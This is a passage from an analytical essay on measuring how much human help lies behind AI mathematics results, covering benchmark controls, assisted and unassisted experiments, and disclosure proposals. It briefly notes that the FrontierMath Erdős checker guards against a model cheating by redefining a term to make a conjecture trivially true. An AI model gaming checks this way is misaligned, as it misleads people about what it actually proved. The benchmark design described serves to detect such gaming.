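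Standards can also rise after each success, so that the AI never gets credit. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described this temptation in an interview with Epoch AI, noting that mathematicians often judge how hard a problem was by the finished proof, and that a proof a model produced at the press of a button can easily seem to have taken little skill. Standards for human help can rise in the same way. Someone who learns that a researcher typed "keep going" may decide that the run was assisted, although nobody would have objected to such a message beforehand.

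Writing the rules in advance prevents this, but the rules may turn out to be poor. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve an olympiad's hardest problem. To avoid arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024, when this was the case, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but failed problem 3. It would not have met his definition even without the time limit, although it solved the problem that contestants found hardest.

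Loose wording such as "primarily" avoids some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* covers the case where someone proves that one of its open problems has no solution of the kind it asks for. Epoch marks the problem as solved by AI if the proof was "primarily AI-generated" and removes it if the work was mainly human. This works when either the AI or the humans did nearly everything, but two reasonable judges could disagree about a collaboration like Alpöge's.

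A question about unaided work can also miss most of the economic effect. Suppose AI always needs an hour of an expert's advice to solve a kind of engineering problem that used to take the expert a month. A question about whether AI can solve these problems unaided would never settle as Yes, even though each expert could solve more than a hundred times as many. Employers and governments planning for this need a separate forecast of output, such as how many of these problems firms will solve in a year with any amount of human help, and at what cost.

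## Benchmarks that fix or measure human help

Forecasters have to guess how much humans contributed to an announced result, largely because the company that announced it also set the conditions. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Its organisers set the conditions, so they can rule out most hidden help before testing starts.

Benchmark designers can use six controls. If they choose the problems in advance and publish every result, nobody can quietly drop the failures. A fixed budget keeps a developer from getting a success through a thousand extra attempts. A published harness lets outsiders see how much work people put into the software, and a ban on messages during the run keeps people from steering the system. Independent graders who don't know which system wrote an answer cannot favour one.

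### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom had earlier criticised people for using his whole database of Erdős problems as a test of AI, because it mixes famous questions with forgotten ones that turn out to be easy. For the new benchmark he picked 68 conjectures that were open in August and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

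Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list five shortcomings of announced results. The first four are Tao's complaints about the public evidence, and the last is their own:

| Shortcoming of announced results | Control in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Developers announce successes but not failures | Epoch AI reports the outcome for all 68 conjectures |
| Developers often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts | Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time |
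| Nobody outside knows how much mathematicians guided the model | Models work alone in a published harness |
| Part of the solution may already be in the literature | No complete solution to any of the conjectures was known in August 2026 |
| Developers don't try different models on the same problems | All models face the same conjectures under the same conditions |

The control for existing literature is the weakest. It rules out copying a finished proof, but a model can still solve an open problem by making a small change to a known method.

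Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Benchmarks that ask for a particular object, such as a graph with certain properties, may include impossible tasks because the object may not exist. Epoch AI thinks between 10% and 40% of the problems in its own benchmark of that kind have no solution of the required form.

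The model has no internet access, but it has programming tools, a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. When it submits a proof, a program called Comparator checks it on a separate machine image that the model cannot alter. Comparator also guards against cheating, such as redefining a word in the conjecture to make the statement trivially true. It would reject such a proof because the definition would no longer match the trusted copy.

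Epoch AI first ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions concerns graphs that are almost "bipartite". A graph is bipartite if its dots can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was extremely close to bipartite. Astra proved that three colours are enough when the pieces are close enough to bipartite. This took 15 hours and cost $218. The other solution, a proof about the prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers, took 16 hours and cost $247.

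Astra also solved the most historic problem on the list during the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the solution out of the score because it went over budget. In 1931, Erdős asked about sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of members has a different total. He conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra found sets that violate this for any fraction, however small. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of a model that turned out to be about half as expensive. At the correct prices, the solution cost $405. It is clearly still evidence of what AI can do, but scores are only comparable across models if the organisers keep to the budget.

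### What repeated attempts added

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and reported them separately from the score. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (nearly bipartite graphs) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
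| 1 (sets with different totals) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five and failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the others. It can solve a few conjectures almost every time but, at these budgets, has little or no chance on most of the rest, so a score of 3% doesn't mean a 3% chance on each. Two successes against none would normally be too small a difference to rank models, but Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

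Spending more led to more solutions, but each one cost more on average. The main run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, although some of that was spent solving problem 74 six times.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, a quarter of the list in about two months, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came from OpenAI's October release. The 17 solutions don't give a success rate for AI, because people obtained them under varied conditions and some may have involved expert help. They do show that AI could solve more than 3% of the list that autumn. The 3% score measures only what one model could prove alone, in Lean, for $300.

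Published solutions will gradually spoil the test, because later models may learn them in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on what remains. If all 17 were dropped, the remaining 51 would probably be harder on average than the original list, so a later model could score lower on them than Astra did on the original list and still be better at mathematics.

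Requiring a Lean proof may also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model that found such an argument within its $300 limit might reach the limit before formalising it. All 66 of Astra's uncounted failures and near misses ran past the intended limit or stopped at it, so some may have contained correct ideas that it could not write out in time, but only experts reading the logs could tell.

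### First Proof's second and third rounds

First Proof has mathematicians read the answers, which avoids the work of formalising them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that, in the first round, outsiders sometimes could not tell how much a model had done by itself and how much mathematicians had coaxed out of it. The organisers therefore ran every test themselves in the second round.

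Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed their unpublished problems, with proofs of at most eight pages, and wrote down beforehand how hard and how new they thought each solution was.
2. A separate expert checked each human solution.
3. The organisers loaded each AI system onto a rented computer, gave it all ten problems at once and collected the answers within 24 hours. Nobody could send it anything in between.
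4. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to two or three referees from a group of 30.
5. They published the problems, answers, referee reports, costs, code and logs.

An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if a referee would trust a specialist to make them without checking the result. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that some answers were borderline, so the scores are given as ranges. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five problems right. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which several models advise one another, got six or seven. ChatGPT's answers cost $117 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $3,186, about 27 times as much.

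Even when a benchmark's problems are unpublished, AI systems can still draw on published human work. The geometer Richard Schwartz adapted one problem from his own published work on Möbius strips, changing it so that no system could simply quote his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of them reused his labels for the parts of the figure without citing the paper, which would count as plagiarism in a human submission. They still passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail a correct solution over its citations. Given Schwartz's prediction, a forecaster can interpret the result as a strong adaptation of known work but weak evidence of invention. But on a problem about random equations, one system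 found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers had referees grade correctness, exposition and attribution separately. An incorrect answer could score below zero, whereas a blank one scored zero, which gave systems a reason not to waste a referee's time. An answer counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems, and Jiang and colleagues give their scores:

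| System | Models it used | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra on its own | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that each system had 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers cost $1,888, and Astra's seven cost $36, or about $5 each. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative marks for exposition, so a mathematician would have found those proofs correct but hard to read.

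This is some of the best evidence for answering sceptics of the autumn's announcements. Hints during the run or selection among finished answers cannot explain a result of nine out of ten. The organisation has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it spends none of that money on its editors, and the blind grading and published logs would make favouritism hard to hide. People wrote the ProofCouncil harness, but they finished it before seeing the problems.

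MerLean had access to Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. A harness can evidently make a good model perform worse, and anyone who had tested Astra only through MerLean would have badly underestimated it. Technical faults can also lead people to underestimate a system when nobody is allowed to step in. In June, ProofCouncil lost its answer to one problem because of a fault, and timeouts corrupted part of the run of Princeton's Momus. In everyday use, somebody would have restarted it.

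### Comparing one round with another

First Proof reports that both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model answered two more problems correctly in October than in June. The improvement is probably real, since both moved to a much stronger model, but the scores alone can't show how large it is. The October round had different problems, a limit of 12 pages instead of eight on the length of the human proof, and a new scale for the referees. For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two rounds.

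Ten is also a small sample for problems that vary so much in difficulty. In June, one problem had taken its authors a few hours, while another had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort. Replacing two problems that took months with two that took hours could raise the score by two points without any change in the models.

Before June, the organisers also let contributors try candidate problems on several current models for up to 30 minutes each, partly to make sure that no standard approach worked. Those models solved none of the final ten. This screening makes the set harder than a random selection of mathematicians' unpublished lemmas, so a system that scores 70% on it could do better on the lemmas that come up in ordinary work.

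The simplest way to compare rounds would be to run an old model alongside the new ones. If the organisers had also given October's problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the difference between its score and Astra's would have come from the models alone. Running Astra on June's problems would be less useful because the solutions are now public.

### Choosing problems at random

Controls on how the AI is run don't stop the organisers from choosing problems that favour or handicap it. Bloom chose some of the hardest problems he could find, and seven of his 68 are about sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead gathered conjectures from recent mathematics papers, used language models to remove those that were not really open, then picked 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

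OpenAI's models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200 problems (70 counterexamples and 55 proofs). About 84% of these solutions, or roughly half of the sample, passed a check by another copy of the model. The median attempt cost less than $2. No expert has checked the solutions, so the true success rate could be much lower.

Many of the counterexamples were also less impressive than they sound. One was a graph with a single dot, which refutes a conjecture only because its authors forgot to exclude trivial cases. Jenne and colleagues had the models grade the counterexamples that passed the check. The models judged about 60% of those from the first two attempts to be examples that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try.

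Even so, the rate of about 50% here is far higher than the 3% on Bloom's list, though some of the same models were tested on both. The lenient checking explains some of the difference, but the choice of problems must explain much of it. Forecasters should use random samples to predict when AI will settle most of the conjectures in an average new paper, and lists like Bloom's to predict progress on celebrated problems.

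Jenne and colleagues also disclose a small human intervention. After reading some of the first answers, they turned off web search for later attempts because the model seemed to be reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem. The change was generic and a script could repeat it, but people decided to make it after looking at the output partway through.

### Work outside mathematics

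Few other kinds of work have an automatic checker like Lean, so people usually have to judge the results. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's score was 2.5% in October 2025. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the graders kept the same standard, that is very fast progress. A client using Fable 5.2 would still have to identify the roughly 59% of projects that fell short, and the score doesn't measure that work.

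Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work. It tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI companies can also count how often their own staff have to step in. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided completion rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

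This is close to what forecasters want to know, but OpenAI's figure covers the tasks that researchers handed to an agent, and that set isn't fixed. If researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the rate will understate progress. If they keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail, the rate will overstate how much of their research agents could do alone.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This figure is compatible with OpenAI's, though it sounds much more pessimistic, because OpenAI counted tasks of a certain length that people had delegated, while DeepMind counted changes to its code. A single correction could also put a change among the 88%, so the figure measures how often people took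 part but not how much they did.

### Running the same tasks with and without help

A ban on help reveals what a system can do alone, but it can't tell a forecaster how much difference help would have made. For that, researchers would need to run the same tasks with the same model and computing budget under three conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| Condition | What people may do after the start | Tasks completed out of 100 |
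|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 30 |
| Generic help | A script sends fixed messages at fixed times, such as "keep going" or "check your last step" | 42 |
| Expert help | A specialist who doesn't know the solution reads the work and sends any message | 60 |

A company that ran only the version with expert help could truthfully announce that its system completed 60% of the tasks. The experiment would show that the system could complete 30% with no help and another 12% with only a script. A forecaster could then put the system's practical ability without experts at 42%, and treat the other 18 points as work that still depends on finding an expert.

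With 100 tasks, the estimates of these differences would be rough. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 4 to 32 for the expert's 18 points and slightly below zero to 25 for the script's 12 points. With ten tasks, as in First Proof, both intervals would be about three times as wide. Several runs per task would help, as would more than one specialist, since a single expert may be unusually good or bad at guiding a model.

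The experiment could also measure k, the factor by which help extends the length of task a system can do. Suppose the system succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks when unaided, on three-hour tasks with generic help and on six-hour tasks with an expert. The total k is 3. If the unaided length doubles every d = 89 days, someone who mistakes expert-assisted work for unaided work will be off by d × log2(k), or 141 days. But 52 of those days come from generic help, which anyone can already automate, so only the other 89 depend on the model improving.

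Graders should not know which condition produced an answer. Researchers should also log every intervention, including ones that leave no message, such as a change to the harness or a choice between two drafts. The log would allow a test that is impossible with human collaborators. Researchers can save the system's state just before an expert's hint, then continue from that point in ten copies with the hint and ten without. If eight copies finish the task with the hint and two without it, the hint was very valuable, but if seven finish without it, the model would probably have succeeded anyway.

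Nobody seems to have published all three conditions for the same research tasks. First Proof's October results come closest to comparing unaided work with generic help. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, but it also consulted other companies' models. Jenne and colleagues passed the first model's unresolved attempts to a second and then a third, which together proposed 43 more solutions. Each model was stronger than the one before, so it isn't clear how much the earlier attempts contributed. METR's randomized trial varied the AI rather than the human help, with programmers working either with or without AI.

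First Proof already has unpublished problems, complete logs and blind referees. To add expert help, its organisers would need to recruit a second specialist in each field who has not seen the solution and is willing to spend a day guiding a model. At October's prices, running Astra on all ten problems would cost $36, so nearly all the expense would be the specialists' time.

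## What developers and authors should disclose

Most AI milestones happen outside benchmarks, so forecasters rely on what developers and authors choose to publish. To judge how much a system did alone, a forecaster would want every message people sent during the run, the number of failed attempts, the total cost, and the earlier work the model could draw on. Several groups proposed disclosure rules in 2026, mainly to protect credit and to ensure people can understand and check the results. Some of these rules would help a forecaster much more than others.

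### What the advisory group recommends

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, has made the most detailed proposal for companies. After OpenAI announced that it had many new results but gave no details, the group asked mathematicians how a company should release such results, and more than 600 replied. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026.

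For each result that nobody yet understands, the group wants the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently. A forecaster could check the prompts for expert hints and use the citations to see how much of a proof was new.

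Another recommendation is that the company explain how AI came to be used on each problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. That would give forecasters a success rate, although the company would decide which problems count as comparable.

The recommendations leave some gaps. They cover problems the model never solved but not failed runs on a problem it eventually solved, so a proof that took 100 runs could look like one that took a single run. They also don't mention the harness. The group only encourages companies to publish the model's original output, which would show how much of it people had repaired.

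The largest gap in the recommendations is for results that people understand. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends only the traditional steps of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Anyone can check Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, so he could follow these recommendations without publishing his prompts, the information forecasters most need from that case.

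### Labels, cards and public lists

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is a statement of principles that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. It recommends that authors add a section to each paper about the tools and computing resources they used. A forecaster would learn from this section which model the authors used and perhaps how much computing it needed, but not what people did or how often the model failed.

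The declaration also says that credit and responsibility belong only to humans. The August paper on the zeta function breaks this rule by naming Claude as its author, but a forecaster can learn more about who did what from the note on its first page than from a list of tools.

In February 2026 the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia, the Gemini-based system that had attempted 700 Erdős problems, proposed a two-part scale. A letter indicates autonomy, with H for mainly human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous AI work. A number from 0 to 4 indicates the result's importance, from negligible to landmark. On this scale, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 would probably be C4.

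The letter C covers both a mathematician who supplied the main idea and one who only filled in details. The Aletheia team therefore also proposed interaction cards, short records attached to a paper that show the main exchanges between the people and the model. Readers can use a card to judge whether a hint was decisive. But the authors choose which exchanges to include, and a card for a successful result doesn't cover failures on other problems.

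Tian and Narayanan recommend describing each stage of the research separately. They use five scales:

| Part of the work | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | People supply the exact problem | AI reshapes a question from people | AI comes up with the question |
| Finding the solution | A direct prompt | A long dialogue | A harness or a team of agents |
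| Checking the reasoning | Nobody has checked all of it | The authors, or an independent expert | A proof assistant such as Lean |
| Checking calculations | No calculation needed for the proof | Ordinary numerical evidence, or a rigorous certificate | A certificate that others have repeated or a program has formally verified |
| Writing the paper | AI writes it | Authors revise an AI draft | People write or reorganise it |

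The separate scales keep a strength on one from hiding a weakness on another. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to calculate, to within a hundredth of a bit, how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Rigorous certificates support the numerical part of the proof, but he said publicly that he did not fully understand the argument connecting those numbers to the theorem. Tian and Narayanan therefore treat the result as provisional.

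Different parts of the same paper may also need separate descriptions. Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami report that AI systems produced the proof of their main theorem under high-level direction, but that they themselves chose the constructions and questions for an extension of it. A single label such as "AI-assisted" would not show this difference.

The scale for solutions describes how the work was done, not how much help the model had. In a long dialogue, a person could supply the key idea or only encouragement. The scale for problems relies on authors' reports, and authors may not want to admit that a machine thought of the question. Tian and Narayanan raise this concern, and their finding that people chose the problem in all 24 cases could partly reflect what authors were willing to report.

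Terence Tao's public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems labels other people's results in a similar way. Four labels cover results in which AI played the main part: AI standalone, AI alongside existing literature, AI building on existing literature, and AI collaborating with humans. Others cover supporting work such as literature searches, rewriting and formalisation. The list also records whether a result is a full solution, a partial one or an incorrect proof.

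In early 2026 Scientific American reported that about 100 problems had moved to "solved" since October 2025. Most moved because an AI tool found an existing solution, but AI produced at least two of the solutions with little human input. Treating all 100 as evidence of independent research would be a serious mistake, which the labels help readers avoid. The labels can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the list includes only the failures that somebody reported. Tao observed at the time that the most autonomous solutions tended to be short and to use standard techniques, but that pattern soon went out of date and does not describe OpenAI's best results from October.

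Jiang and colleagues want researchers to record the whole workflow, including the exact statement to prove, the model and its tools, the resources used, every human intervention and the history of reviews. This record is close to what a forecaster would want, but it takes the most work to prepare.

| Proposal | What people contributed | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group | Prompts | Number of comparable unsolved problems | Yes |
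| Leiden Declaration | No | No | Computing resources |
| Aletheia team | A letter, and the main exchanges | No | No |
| Tian and Narayanan | A description of each stage | No | No |
| Tao's list | A label | Only those that people report | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Every intervention | Not specifically | Yes |

The advisory group's proposal would be the most useful to forecasters, because only it would require developers to report how many problems the model failed to solve.

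### OpenAI's October release, item by item

OpenAI published its 372 groups of results a week after the recommendations appeared, and said it had drawn on them. This is how the release compares:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model |
| Search for related ideas and cite them | Promised better citations in future releases |
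| Write in the style of a normal paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and is exploring alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | For ten results |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | For the same ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
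| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results, with more promised |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems |
| Explain how it chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

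The number of problems attempted was the most valuable disclosure because it let forecasters calculate a success rate. They could not do this for OpenAI's ten results in August.

The prompts are the largest omission. OpenAI says most results took a single prompt, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) also reports this statement. If accurate, it rules out steering for most of the release. But a single prompt can still contain an expert's idea, and outsiders can read the prompts for fewer than 3% of the results.

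OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company chose the ten prompts. If it had picked them at random and none contained mathematical hints, a forecaster could be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of all the prompts did. A hundred random prompts without hints would lower that limit to less than 3%. Prompts picked for display can't support this kind of estimate.

OpenAI says it published the extra details for scientific transparency. It argues that it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists sooner, and says it is working on a responsible release of the model. Releasing the model would help forecasters more than releasing the remaining prompts, because outsiders could then test the same model on problems they chose.

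The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics, rejected the release the next day in *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It denied that the release advances mathematics, called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association pointed out that the advisory group had begun its recommendations by asking companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

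The association is right that OpenAI ignored this request. But the advisory group wrote its other recommendations for companies that would ignore it, and OpenAI followed some of them. The association's objections are about how mathematics should work, not whether the model solved the problems. If companies followed the request, forecasters would learn about a model's mathematical ability only after its release, and they would know even less if companies kept testing but stopped publishing.

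### What authors disclose in practice

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

This rise could come from more AI use, more disclosure or both. If half of the authors who used AI disclosed it in both months, use rose from 8% to 50%. If 40% of authors used AI in both months, use didn't rise at all, and the share of those users who disclosed it rose from one in ten to more than six in ten. Neither extreme is likely, but a forecaster who treats the acknowledgements as a direct measure of use will probably overestimate how fast use grew. The Leiden Declaration appeared in June, in the middle of this period, and may have encouraged some authors to disclose.

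Computer scientists have had disclosure rules for longer. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a policy. All four major professional societies also had one, but none specified which details authors should give.

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 researchers to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. Respondents rated generating artificial data 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, but rated polishing text much lower. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when people did most of it.

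They then used a language model to examine 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, and found that authors mostly disclosed what readers cared about least. At one of them, ICLR 2026, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the paper and only 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data. Authors probably use AI far more often for editing than for generating data, so the gap doesn't prove they hid anything.

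Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, word for word, that a language model had only polished the writing and had played no part in the ideas or experiments. The statement may be true of all 95, but authors who copy a statement have not described their own work, so a forecaster should give it little weight.

Researchers also expect less disclosure from each other than forecasters need. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted authors to name the model, but without the name readers can't tell whether a result came from the latest system or one that is a year old. Respondents also thought disclosure was less necessary when people did most of the work, though this matters to forecasters just as much as knowing when a machine did.

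### Authors who hide the machine

A company that sells AI gains when readers credit its model, but researchers who fear for their own credit have the opposite incentive.

Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules on this. That is about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using such tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). The researchers suggest that stigma may explain the low rate.

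Later figures are higher but still leave a large gap between acknowledged and detected use. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge a language model, while Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) covers papers published the previous December. The two figures cover different sets of papers, and most of the signs may come from help with English, which is weak evidence of research ability. Even so, the gap is too wide for acknowledgements to be a reliable count of use.

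Hidden AI help makes models look less capable than they are, and it can also distort trends. If authors disclose more of this help as attitudes relax, AI's contribution will seem to grow faster than it does.

Fear of losing credit is reasonable. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which readers rated research summaries lowest for quality and trust when they were labelled as written entirely by AI. They also warn that authors who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and so face bias. They suggest showing reviewers such disclosures only after the reviewers have judged the paper. Journals could do the same with all disclosures that don't affect whether the work is correct, and publish them with the paper.

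### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that prompts and harnesses are trade secrets, which is a fair reason to withhold a harness that took months to build. They also have reason to withhold a full record of a model's reasoning, because rivals could train their own models on it. But rivals would learn very little from the number of problems a model failed to solve. A company could also show confidential records to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did with METR, although readers then have to trust the reviewer and accept the company's redactions.

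Leech and colleagues criticise OpenAI for describing its ten compressed summaries as "reasoning traces". The prompts matter more than summaries or traces for measuring human help. A developer's summary of the reasoning could leave out a hint from a person that a complete list of messages would include.

Safety can also justify keeping some details private. If a model found a way to break a widely used cipher, publishing the prompts might help criminals repeat the attack. The company could still report how many messages people sent, whether any of them contained mathematical ideas, how long the run lasted and how many other ciphers the model failed to break.

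How much effort disclosure takes depends on how people worked. After an automated run, the messages and costs are already in a log, so publishing them is easy. A mathematician who has spent six months talking to three models and to colleagues can't reconstruct everything. Tian and Narayanan recommend only that authors describe the main contributions where they can separate them, and otherwise give an overall account of who did what.

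The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can verify a developer's account, since even a complete log of a run can miss a suggestion that a colleague made before it began. Developers could publish a digital fingerprint of the log as soon as a run ends, which would expose later changes but not omissions. Rerunning the system is a stronger test, especially if outsiders do it. Epoch AI links to transcripts from some of its own runs on FrontierMath Erdős, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran, so readers of those transcripts don't have to rely on the developer's account.

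A false statement is more useful than silence in that someone can later prove it wrong. Presto's claims about its drive-through software led to a legal finding only because the company had put them in writing.

### A short form

A developer or author could answer nine questions on a single page. The answers below are for one of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. The conjecture is that, given a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it, no yes-or-no question about the original reveals more about the copy than asking for the value of a single bit. The answers come from OpenAI's announcement, Dent's report, and Tian and Narayanan's study.

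| Question | Answer for OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|
| Who posed the problem, and who chose it for the model? | People had posed it as a conjecture. OpenAI included it among about 4,000 problems, without explaining its choice in the announcement |
| Which model and harness? | An unnamed internal model. Harness unknown |
| What did people send to the system? | Unknown. OpenAI says most results in the release took one prompt |
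| How many attempts failed? | The model had no reported result on about 3,600 other problems. Failed runs on this one unknown |
| What did it cost? | Unknown. The average for the release was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| What earlier solutions could the model have seen? | Three teams using AI posted proofs in September 2026. Whether the model had access to them is unknown |
| Who chose or edited the output? | The public record mentions no substantial rewriting by people |
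| Who or what checked it? | Lean, including the conjecture itself |
| Who holds the full log? | OpenAI |

The proof is very likely correct, but the form doesn't show how much of it the model had to find itself. The question about earlier solutions matters most here. If the model finished before September, or had no access to work from that month, it solved an open problem. If it could read the other teams' papers, it may only have adapted a known proof. OpenAI could settle this in one sentence saying when the run took place, when the training data ended and whether the model could search the web.

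Journals and conferences could require the form from anyone who submits a paper, but companies can publish elsewhere, as OpenAI did. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, the preprint server arXiv already bans authors for a year if a submission contains indisputable evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote. That rule doesn't penalize nondisclosure, but arXiv could add a disclosure requirement to its submission page.

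The experts whom companies ask to vouch for their results have more influence. OpenAI wanted a committee of outside specialists to examine its Yang–Mills proof. Even without a new law, such a committee could refuse to endorse a result until the developer completes the form, and forecasting sites could settle a question about unaided work as No, or leave it open, when the developer has not published the record.

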